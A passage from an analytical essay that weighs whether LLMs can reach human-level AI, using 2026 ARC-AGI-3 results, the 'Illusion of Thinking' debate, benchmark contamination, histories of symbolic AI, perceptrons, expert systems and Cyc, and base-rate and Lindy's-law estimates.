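| September 2026 | Third | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness |

At launch, scores on the third version were measured against the second-best of ten first-time human players, but ARC Prize's September analysis uses the median player who finished the level. If the median player needs twice as many actions as the second-best, this change multiplies the score for a completed level by at most four, so it can't explain most of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

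When the third version of the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In early July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that he expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year. They did so in two months under one way of running it.

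### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the third version, in a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer and keeps none of the model's reasoning between moves except the notes the model chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories (compaction).

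OpenAI had complained about the standard approach in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

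OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs support OpenAI's point. With private reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the standard one, and memory accounts for most of the gap between the two harnesses.

The right figure for comparing Astra with earlier models is 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. The 99.9% figure seems the better guide to what the system can do, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and OpenAI's ordinary products use the same memory features. So the claim in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the test is fair for that configuration. It would not be fair if the harness contained advice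 about particular games. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency, because it thought an AI would have to explore much more before understanding a game. In its notes, Astra worked out each game's rules and recorded them in a compact notation it had invented, which is very close to the adaptation Chollet had said LLMs lacked.

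### Whether the critics were wrong

On one reading, these scores refuted the critics. On another, the systems changed so much that the original claim about plain LLMs still stands.

There is good evidence for the second reading. GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025 without reasoning training, scored only about 10% on the first version. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists such "base LLMs" separately from reasoning systems. The best LLM entry in 2024 adjusted its parameters for each puzzle, and according to Chollet it would have scored 1–2% otherwise. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey of ARC methods, attributes high performance to hybrids that combine program synthesis with adaptation during the test. Chollet suggested that o3 was in effect searching through possible chains of thought, a kind of program search in ordinary language.

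But OpenAI's researchers described o1, the predecessor of o3, as just an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the result of more of the same training. Tools don't explain the later results either. ARC Prize separately tested Astra in a set-up where it could write and run code, but the 62.7% and 99.9% came from harnesses that didn't allow this.

The 2024 interview also shows that Chollet and his opponents disagreed about how hard it would be to add what scaling lacked. Patel described the optimists' view that the addition, probably reinforcement learning for deliberate reasoning, would be fairly straightforward. Chollet replied that it was the hard and unobvious part, and that this was an empirical question. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later. Chollet was right that text prediction alone wouldn't solve ARC, which the optimists Patel described already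 accepted, but he was wrong about how difficult the addition would be.

Astra appears to belong to the LLM approach, since it combines text prediction with reinforcement learning. The results are therefore strong evidence against one claimed limit, that this approach can't adapt to unfamiliar tasks. They also count against the claim that scaling alone is enough, since plain models did badly.

ARC results are weaker evidence that the approach will reach human level. In 2019 Chollet speculated that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but warned that he might be as wrong as those who had expected chess programs to lead to general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry, that ARC may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Even within that class, a correct answer may not show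 that a model has learned the puzzle's rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases, which is the question *PotARCin* (2026) examines.

ARC Prize now calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim it is AGI. The foundation had said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. It notes that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite endings, and is considering tests of open-ended innovation.

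Chollet reviewed that statement before publication. His recent claims are narrower than those he made in 2024. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining, the initial training on text, "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that future progress will come from systems that adapt to new problems, which he now works on at his own laboratory. Astra's scores are consistent with both statements because Astra had extensive training after pretraining.

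The 2024 version of Chollet's argument is still in circulation. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He made that remark in the same interview, six months before the o3 result. The scores on all three versions of ARC-AGI contradict the claim that no model has come close on the benchmark.

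### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* to have found a different limit. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty can be increased in a controlled way without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying pairs across a river.

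On small puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to produce less reasoning, although they had plenty of their output allowance left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as an author. Lawsen argued that models were failing because they couldn't or wouldn't print such long answers, and that they did well when asked for a program that generates the moves. He also pointed out that the river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet Apple had counted them as failures. He later said he had written the paper partly as a joke and that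 it contained mistakes, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

The output limit explains only part of the collapse. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed are enough for 12 discs but not for 13, and the models failed before reaching 12. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of Apple's experiments and asked for the moves in stages, but models still had trouble at around eight discs. The models did solve river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, though puzzles that large need a bigger boat, which makes the solution repetitive. One of the models Apple tested had also failed with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves, so impossible puzzles explain only part of the failure on river puzzles.

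A small error rate per move is enough to produce a collapse. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time completes 31 moves correctly 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves almost never. People would also fail if they had to recite a thousand moves without checking. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about whether LLMs can reach human level, with a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1.

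*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) later showed that the limit was avoidable. The system asked a small LLM for one move at a time, took a vote among repeated answers, and completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc puzzle. The researchers had told the model how to choose each move, so the experiment tested whether it could carry out a method reliably, not whether it could find one.

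### Limits that critics still claim

The domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025 are a useful guide to the remaining gaps. Each domain is worth up to ten points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
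| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points, but three domains didn't improve. A straight line through the totals would reach 100 in early 2029 even if the models' ability to store new memories stayed at zero. The total also depends on the choice to weight all domains equally. If long-term memory is essential to most jobs, a system with 90 points and no memory may be much further from human level than its total suggests.

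**Learning after training.** Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models zero for storing long-term memories because neither kept anything from one conversation to the next. Updating a model's parameters can teach it new facts but tends to erase old ones. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues at Meta found that ordinary retraining on new facts cut a small model's score on older factual questions by 89%. Updating only a few selected memory slots cut it by 11%, and the model learned just as much.

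The leading systems have instead improved mainly through better notes and summaries within a task, with much less progress on learning that lasts from one task to the next. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much better notes and summaries can add, but not whether Astra would play its hundredth game better for having played the first 99, as an employer would expect of a person.

**Learning from few examples.** Whether this limit has moved depends on whether training counts as experience. In a new game, Astra now learns from fewer actions than most people need. But a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the early teens, while Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many.

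Much of the models' success on ARC seems to depend on that earlier training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on ARC puzzles alone and got 44% on the first version and 7% on the second. Other methods can also learn from very little data. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.33% on the second version's public puzzles with a program that has no neural network. Both results are far below the best verified system's 92.5%. Chollet's formula still gives an LLM a lower intelligence score for its vast prior knowledge, even when it learns a new game quickly. But a system that does nearly all human cognitive work would be human-level no matter how much text it was trained on. The need for so much data matters mainly for work that has few written records.

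**Reliability.** METR's original time-horizon paper found that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time, and that both lengths were doubling at about the same rate. Reliability in this sense has clearly improved, but it is still far below what many jobs need. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three, extending the kind of curve METR fits gives a 99% horizon of less than five minutes, which would have to double nearly seven times to reach an eight-hour day. This estimate is rough because there is little data at that end of the curve.

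In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models for qualities such as giving the same result on repeated attempts and coping with small changes to a task. They found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Voting among repeated answers helps on a puzzle with simple, separate steps, but much less when the model makes the same mistake on every attempt.

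### Contaminated and flawed tests

All of these results depend on sound tests. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data, which lets the model pass by recall. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method works consistently across all kinds of contamination. They also describe an experiment with multiple-choice tests in which commercial models could guess wrong options that had been hidden from them. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before.

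Practice on similar material is harder to prevent than leaked answers. ARC Prize keeps its main test puzzles off the web, but a developer can generate millions of similar ones, and Chollet warned in 2024 that this could eventually beat the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports new forms of contamination and argues that the performance of reasoning models is still limited by what their training covers. In one case, Gemini 3 referred to ARC's colours correctly in its reasoning although the testers had given it only numbers, so it had evidently already learned the format. Astra's result could also owe something to practice on similar games, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell how much.

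Even a modest chance of contamination greatly weakens a result. Suppose the hypothetical milestone, which has a likelihood ratio of 9, has a 30% chance of a leak that guarantees a pass. The chance of passing rises from 90% to 93% if the approach suffices and from 10% to 37% if it stalls, so the ratio falls to 2.5. A pass then raises a 20% estimate that the approach suffices to 39%, instead of 69%.

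Flawed tests can understate ability as well as overstate it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers long used to advertise their models. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set), including tests that rejected correct programs. The same audit found that some models could reproduce reference solutions from memory, which raises scores. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23% on a replacement test, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out, compared with over 70% for similar models on the original. They acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, so the gap doesn't show how much of the old score was due to contamination.

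## Earlier approaches and the confidence placed in them

Benchmarks and trends describe an approach still under way. Researchers were similarly confident in earlier approaches, which have had decades to succeed or stall, so readers can compare what people expected with what happened.

### Symbolic AI

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, told a meeting of operations researchers that there were already machines that think, learn and create. He said that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon had written the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts, including four predictions for the next ten years.

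| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem from the 1930s, in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics value | No agreed date, though David Cope's program EMI fooled an audience with imitation Bach in 1997 |
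| Most psychological theories will be programs, or statements about programs | Partly true by the 1970s, when many psychologists described thinking as information processing |

Simon and Newell based their confidence on a few working programs. One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another composed music, and their own Logic Theorist found proofs in mathematical logic. They warned that successful examples were "still very few", but thought they had the elements of a general theory of problem solving.

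Simon never gave up the predictions. In an email exchange with Rapaport (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He had a point, since a sufficiency claim has no deadline and Deep Blue won by heuristic search, much as he and Newell had expected. But that success weakens their larger claim, because the approach eventually produced a chess champion without producing general intelligence.

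In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (published in 1976), Newell and Simon stated their confidence as an explicit claim of sufficiency, the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, so the system can act on the object or take account of it, or for a process, which the system can then carry out. The hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" Newell and Simon meant that any large enough symbol system could be organised further to show intelligence of human scope.

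They called this an empirical generalisation that could turn out to be false, and gave three kinds of evidence:

- In twenty years researchers had written scores of programs, perhaps hundreds, that showed some intelligence in a particular domain. Chess programs had gone from merely legal play to competing with serious amateurs. No limit had yet appeared, and Newell and Simon attributed the slow pace mainly to a shortage of resources.
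- Programs could simulate how people solve problems. Newell and Simon had taken many of the ideas for their General Problem Solver from recordings of people thinking aloud.
- No rival theory was specific enough to compete. Neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

This was weak evidence by the standard of the likelihood ratio, because programmers could build a narrow program for each of a hundred domains whether or not the method would ever generalise. The lack of rivals was partly a result of where money and people had gone, since most of the field had stopped working on neural networks a few years earlier. The phrase "organised further" also doesn't specify how to do the organising, which was the whole unsolved problem.

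The physical symbol system hypothesis was also hard to refute because its definition fits nearly any general-purpose computer. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* quotes the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who objected that if any signal counts as a symbol, "sufficiency is a given" for anyone who isn't a dualist. An LLM is also a symbol system under that broad definition, so its success would vindicate Newell and Simon without showing that writing down rules was the way to achieve it.

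### Dreyfus, Papert and Lighthill

Critics had questioned the approach long before the lecture. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared researchers' claims with their programs' results and found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard logic textbook, but Hao Wang's program, which was not designed to imitate human heuristics, proved all 52 in under five minutes. Newell and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable translator.

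Dreyfus thought the cause lay in digital computers themselves. In chess, whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, but describing the rest of the position requires knowing which pieces are in danger. People handle this by leaving both ideas a little vague until a decision requires more precision. He argued that a digital program must define everything in advance, so it either ignores the context or defines each idea in terms of the other. He concluded that digital computers could not translate natural language or recognise varied, distorted patterns, and could make only limited progress in chess and Go. He also thought the field was already close to these limits.

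In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a furious reply from MIT, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. He also accused Dreyfus of drawing conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what one a thousand or a million times as large might do. Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play a newer chess program, written by Richard Greenblatt, and it beat him. Papert thought the field was maturing, despite its apparent stagnation. He compared it to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes but later advances came from specialists who could do neither.

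Both men were partly right. Digital computers now play chess and Go better than any person and translate well, so Dreyfus was wrong about their limits. In course slides titled *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judges that neural networks outperform people in three of Dreyfus's four areas, all but problem solving. But translation and pattern recognition improved this much only after researchers stopped trying to write the rules by hand, which is roughly what Dreyfus's account of context would suggest. He also quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities. He assumed this would need new hardware, but a program on an ordinary digital computer can do it.

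In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outside opinion on AI research. He spent two months on the survey that opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, meaning that the number of possibilities to check multiplies with each addition to the problem. Papert's figures illustrate this. A player has about 7 legal moves at a time in checkers and about 30 in chess, so looking six turns ahead involves roughly 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about two turns further ahead in chess, unless it found a way to ignore most of the moves.

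Lighthill found that programs worked when, and only when, their programmers had built in a lot of human knowledge about the particular problem. Respected scientists had written to him that human-level general intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He thought a general-purpose program was as remote as ever and reported a common view that the twentieth century would not produce one, which proved correct. He declined to speculate further ahead. He was less accurate about particular tasks. Machine reading of handwriting seemed completely out of reach to him, but by the late 1990s neural networks were reading a sizeable share of American cheques.

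The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected in the same volume that the general research Lighthill wanted to stop had a proper aim of its own, to find the principles behind intelligent behaviour. The council and much of the academic establishment nevertheless lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

By 1973, an attentive reader could have foreseen that symbolic AI would struggle to become general. Its programs did not transfer from one domain to another, and the computation needed for search grew exponentially. Newell had begun to work on the problem, and according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he spent much of his career after the first programs trying to overcome their inflexibility. But nobody could have told from the same evidence which tasks faster computers would make feasible.

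### Neural networks

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a simulation of the perceptron, a machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After about 50 attempts, the simulation learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. It also reported that later versions were expected to recognise people and translate speech instantly.

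A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and gives one of two answers depending on whether the total is above a threshold. After a mistake, it shifts the weights towards the right answer. Within a few years mathematicians had proved that if some setting of the weights classifies all the examples correctly, this procedure finds one after a finite number of corrections. This proof gave perceptrons a better theoretical foundation than symbolic AI ever had, but it guaranteed only that a perceptron could learn the classifications it could represent.

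In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a perceptron can do. It cannot solve even the two-switch version of the lamp puzzle, in which the lamp lights when exactly one switch is up. Suppose the switches have weights a and b, and the lamp lights when the weights of the switches that are up total more than a threshold t. The lamp must light for either switch alone, so a > t and b > t. It must stay dark when both are down, so t is at least 0, and when both are up, so a + b is at most t. But a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so no weights work. When the lamp depends on many switches, a perceptron needs at least one detector that examines all of them.

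A second layer solves the problem of the two switches. One unit detects whether at least one switch is up, another detects whether both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that layers added power, but nobody had a good way to train them, and their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension to many layers was sterile. The year before, Papert had scolded Dreyfus for inferring from one failed method that no method would succeed. He and Minsky presented their own judgment as a guess for others to test, but few people tested it. Funding and interest had already been moving to symbolic AI, and the book gave researchers another reason to avoid neural networks.

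In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to find how much each weight in each layer contributed to it. Neural networks then had some practical successes, such as reading cheques, but only a minority of researchers worked on them. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and deep learning soon became the field's main approach. Training AlexNet took around 5 × 10^17 operations. The IBM 704 that Rosenblatt used for his demonstration performed about 12,000 operations a second, so the same training would have taken it more than a million years.

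Rosenblatt's critics could foresee that the single-layer perceptron would stall, and they proved it. In 1980 a careful historian would have listed neural networks among the failures. Yet several of the capabilities the Navy promised, including recognising faces and translating speech, eventually came from descendants of the perceptron. No one could reasonably have inferred this later success from the 1958 demonstration, because an approach that led nowhere would have passed it just as easily.

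### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

While confidence in general-purpose programs was falling, some researchers built on the pattern Lighthill had noticed. They reasoned that if programs succeed because of the knowledge in them, AI needs more knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, led the development of expert systems, which hold a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of rules of the form "if these findings, then this conclusion". Lighthill had praised an early one, DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

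The results were good. MYCIN, another Stanford program, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a blind test published in 1979, specialists judged 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the people given the same written cases. The computer maker DEC used XCON to work out which parts each customer's order required, and by 1986 XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

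Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a far larger effort in 1982, the ten-year Fifth Generation project. It aimed to build computers that would converse, translate and reason from large stores of knowledge. They would run on parallel hardware designed for logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements, and the designers wanted between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second. The plan amounted to a claim that logical inference and stored knowledge would be enough for most of what people wanted from an intelligent machine, though this wasn't quite a claim about human-level AI. Other governments took the project seriously, and Britain resumed large-scale AI funding through its Alvey Programme.

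The project ended in the early 1990s after spending roughly $400 million. Its engineers built parallel machines that ran near the lower end of the target speed range, but the machines did not converse or translate as promised. Ordinary computers had also become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted special hardware. Expert systems proved expensive to maintain. XCON grew from under 1,000 rules to more than 10,000, and DEC had to revise many of them every year as its products changed. Systems like it also failed abruptly on cases their builders had not anticipated.

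Feigenbaum, the method's leading advocate, had foreseen some of its limits. In the 1970s he identified its main difficulty, which he called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because extracting rules from experts was slow and experts can't put much of what they know into words. The Japanese planners set a measurable target for inference speed and roughly reached it, but speed was not what limited the method.

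### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. A medical program with no information about people except their symptoms may diagnose a rusty car with measles. In 1984 he started Cyc in Texas, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as that people stay dead after they die and that a glass of water should be carried upright. Lenat argued that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would understand ordinary text well enough to learn the rest by reading. He and Feigenbaum expected Cyc to reach that point in the mid-1990s.

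Unusually for the field, Lenat estimated how much knowledge and labour the job would take. In 1986 he put the knowledge at 250,000 rules. Some published accounts give his labour estimate as 350 person-years and others as 1,000.

| | Estimate in 1986 | After about four decades |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 250,000 rules | About 30 million assertions |
| Labour | 350 or 1,000 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |

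Cyc took two to six times the estimated labour, which is ordinary for a large software project. Its knowledge base grew to 120 times the estimated size, although many of the assertions are simple facts, which count for less than rules. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never began to learn mainly by reading. Lenat's team had gone far past the amount of knowledge he had said would be enough, which is much stronger evidence against his claim than a missed date would have been. If the project had stalled at 100,000 rules for lack of money, he could have said that nobody had tested his idea.

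The AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had worked in the logical tradition himself, argued against Cyc's approach in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He concluded that little of everyday reasoning is deduction, so a large stock of axioms would not reproduce it. Lenat reasonably answered that only building the system would settle the question, but his plan had no point at which the team would have to conclude that the approach had failed.

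### "The Bitter Lesson"

People misjudged earlier approaches in two ways. Simon, Newell, Lenat and the Japanese planners were confident in approaches that stalled. Minsky and Papert dismissed an approach that later worked, and Dreyfus and Lighthill ruled out tasks that digital computers later did well. General scepticism would have prevented some mistakes of the first kind but led to more of the second. The critics were most reliable when they identified a particular mechanism that would fail in a particular kind of system, such as a single layer of weights or an unguided search, and they went wrong when they extended that verdict to systems nobody had built.

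Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher who co-wrote "Reward is enough", drew a more specific rule from the same history in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay. He argued that general methods that use growing computation eventually win by a large margin. In his account, researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs. He cites chess, where deep search won, and Go, where search combined with learning from self-play won. He also cites speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

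All four examples are cases in which general methods won, which makes them a biased sample to generalize from. A fair sample would include general methods that disappointed despite having more computation. In the 1960s logicians hoped that uniform proof procedures would let computers prove any provable theorem, but Lighthill reported that the combinatorial explosion cancelled out the gains from faster machines. Evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select programs, are as general as a method can be, but they have never come close to general intelligence. In 1973 Lighthill drew the opposite lesson to Sutton's, that general methods fail and built-in knowledge works, and the evidence at the time supported him. Sutton can reply that the computers were too small, but then his lesson holds only "in the end", and an advocate of any general method that is currently failing can cite it.

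The examples also relied more on human knowledge than Sutton's account suggests. Grandmasters helped tune Deep Blue's scoring rules. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in a reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), that people designed the image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, which is the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton advises against. People had also labelled the pictures. Human ingenuity was still needed, but it had moved to other parts of the system.

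"The Bitter Lesson" only compares methods, which is the larger difficulty with using it to argue that an approach will reach human-level intelligence. If the lesson is true, methods that scale will beat methods that don't, but the winner could still stop short of human level. The lesson also doesn't help us choose between the current candidates, since LLMs, world models and learning from experience all use as much computation as their developers can afford. Supporters of LLMs often cite the essay, but Sutton, who wrote it, said in 2025 that he doubts LLMs are the way forward, partly because they depend on imitating what people have written.

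### A base rate

The simplest use of history is to count. Laplace's rule of succession converts a record of s successes in n attempts into a probability for the next attempt. It assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible, and the result is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Counting early symbolic AI, the perceptron, expert systems and Cyc as four failed attempts gives the next approach a 1 in 6 chance of success. One could also split early symbolic AI into heuristic search and automated logic, count the Fifth Generation separately from expert systems, and add evolutionary algorithms, cognitive architectures such as Newell's Soar, and the simple reactive robots of the 1980s. That makes nine attempts and lowers the chance to 1 in 11. Or one could argue that there have been only two approaches, symbols and neural networks, and that researchers are still pursuing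 the second. That leaves one failure and a chance of 1 in 3.

The starting assumption affects the estimate about as much as the count does. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to success rates near 0 and 1, which changes the formula to (s + ½)/(n + 1).

| How to count the record | Failures | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI only, with neural networks still running | 1 | 33% | 25% |
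| The four cases above | 4 | 17% | 10% |
| Nine separate approaches | 9 | 9% | 5% |

A count of past failures should define "approach" the same way for them as for the present candidate. If the candidate is a large network trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning, the perceptron was a different approach and its failure belongs in the count. Someone who treats all neural networks since 1958 as one approach can leave it out, but is then defending a much broader claim, which would still be true if LLMs failed and LeCun's networks succeeded. Among symbolic approaches, expert systems and Cyc both relied on the assumption that people could write down what a machine needs to know. They failed for related reasons, so counting them as two independent failures overstates the evidence. Two or three failures is probably a better count than nine, and by Laplace's rule it gives the present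 candidate a 20% to 25% chance of success.

The unbroken run of failures is less striking than it looks, because researchers will stop searching once an approach succeeds, so every approach before the successful one will have failed. The rule also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, although the early ones had perhaps a trillionth of today's computation. This difference in computation is a good reason to raise the estimate for LLMs, but it doesn't determine by how much.

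A base rate gives a starting probability, which should then be updated on the evidence about LLMs. Suppose everything known about LLMs has a combined likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of their being sufficient. Starting probabilities of 1 in 11, 1 in 6 and 1 in 3 then become 50%, 67% and 83%. If the ratio is only 2, they become 17%, 29% and 50%. People who read the current evidence identically can therefore still disagree considerably because they count past approaches differently.

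### How soon a new approach might arrive

If LLMs do stall, history might also suggest how long a successor would take to arrive. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the wait could be short. Even assuming for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a new approach as revolutionary as the transformer, he puts the chance of one within three years at 25%.

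His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. One way to derive it is to assume that the present is a random moment in the transformer's reign as the leading design. There is then a 25% chance that more than three-quarters of the reign is already over. If nine years are at least three-quarters of it, at most three remain. In general, the chance that the reign ends within s years is

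s/(t + s),

and with t = 9 and s = 3 this is 3/12, or 25%. The arithmetic is right.

The answer depends heavily on which past event sets the clock, however. These figures use dates from Alexander's own list of landmarks:

| A change as large as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
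| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The rule that gives a 25% chance of a successor to the transformer by 2029 also gives a 25% chance that none arrives before 2053. A different model gives similar short-term numbers. If changes as large as the transformer arrive at random about every seven years, the interval from 2010 to 2017, the chance of one within three years is 35%. If they arrive about every 15 years, it is 18%. So 25% is a reasonable figure, but it is based on one or two intervals and assumes near-total ignorance.

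Alexander answers two objections. The first is that the easy discoveries may be gone. He replies that the number of researchers has grown quickly and that AI systems will increasingly help. The second is that a new approach might take years to mature, as the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. He replies that most of those five years were spent scaling up, and the laboratories already have the computers. The history of neural networks supports this reply, since they were held back for decades largely by a lack of computing power. But a lack of data also held them back, and an approach that learns from physical experience could not simply reuse the text and training pipelines built for LLMs.

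Another part of the post gives a reason to doubt the estimate. Alexander expects the leading laboratories not to risk new approaches while scaling still brings gains. If he is right and scaling continues, most of the money will not go toward the search during the three years in question, and the discovery would have to come from smaller groups such as LeCun's.

The 25% is also the chance of a change as large as the transformer, which may not be enough for human-level AI. The field has had several changes of that size, and none has yet been enough. If the next one has a 1 in 6 chance of being enough, the chance that such an approach appears within three years is about 4%. If it has an even chance, because deep learning has already solved most of the problem, the figure is about 12%.

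## Surveys of researchers and how far to trust them

A count of past failures leaves out nearly everything that specialists know about current systems, so it makes sense to ask them too. Most surveys are about when human-level AI will arrive, and only a few are about which approach will produce it. The wording of the question varies too much among those few for their results to form a trend.

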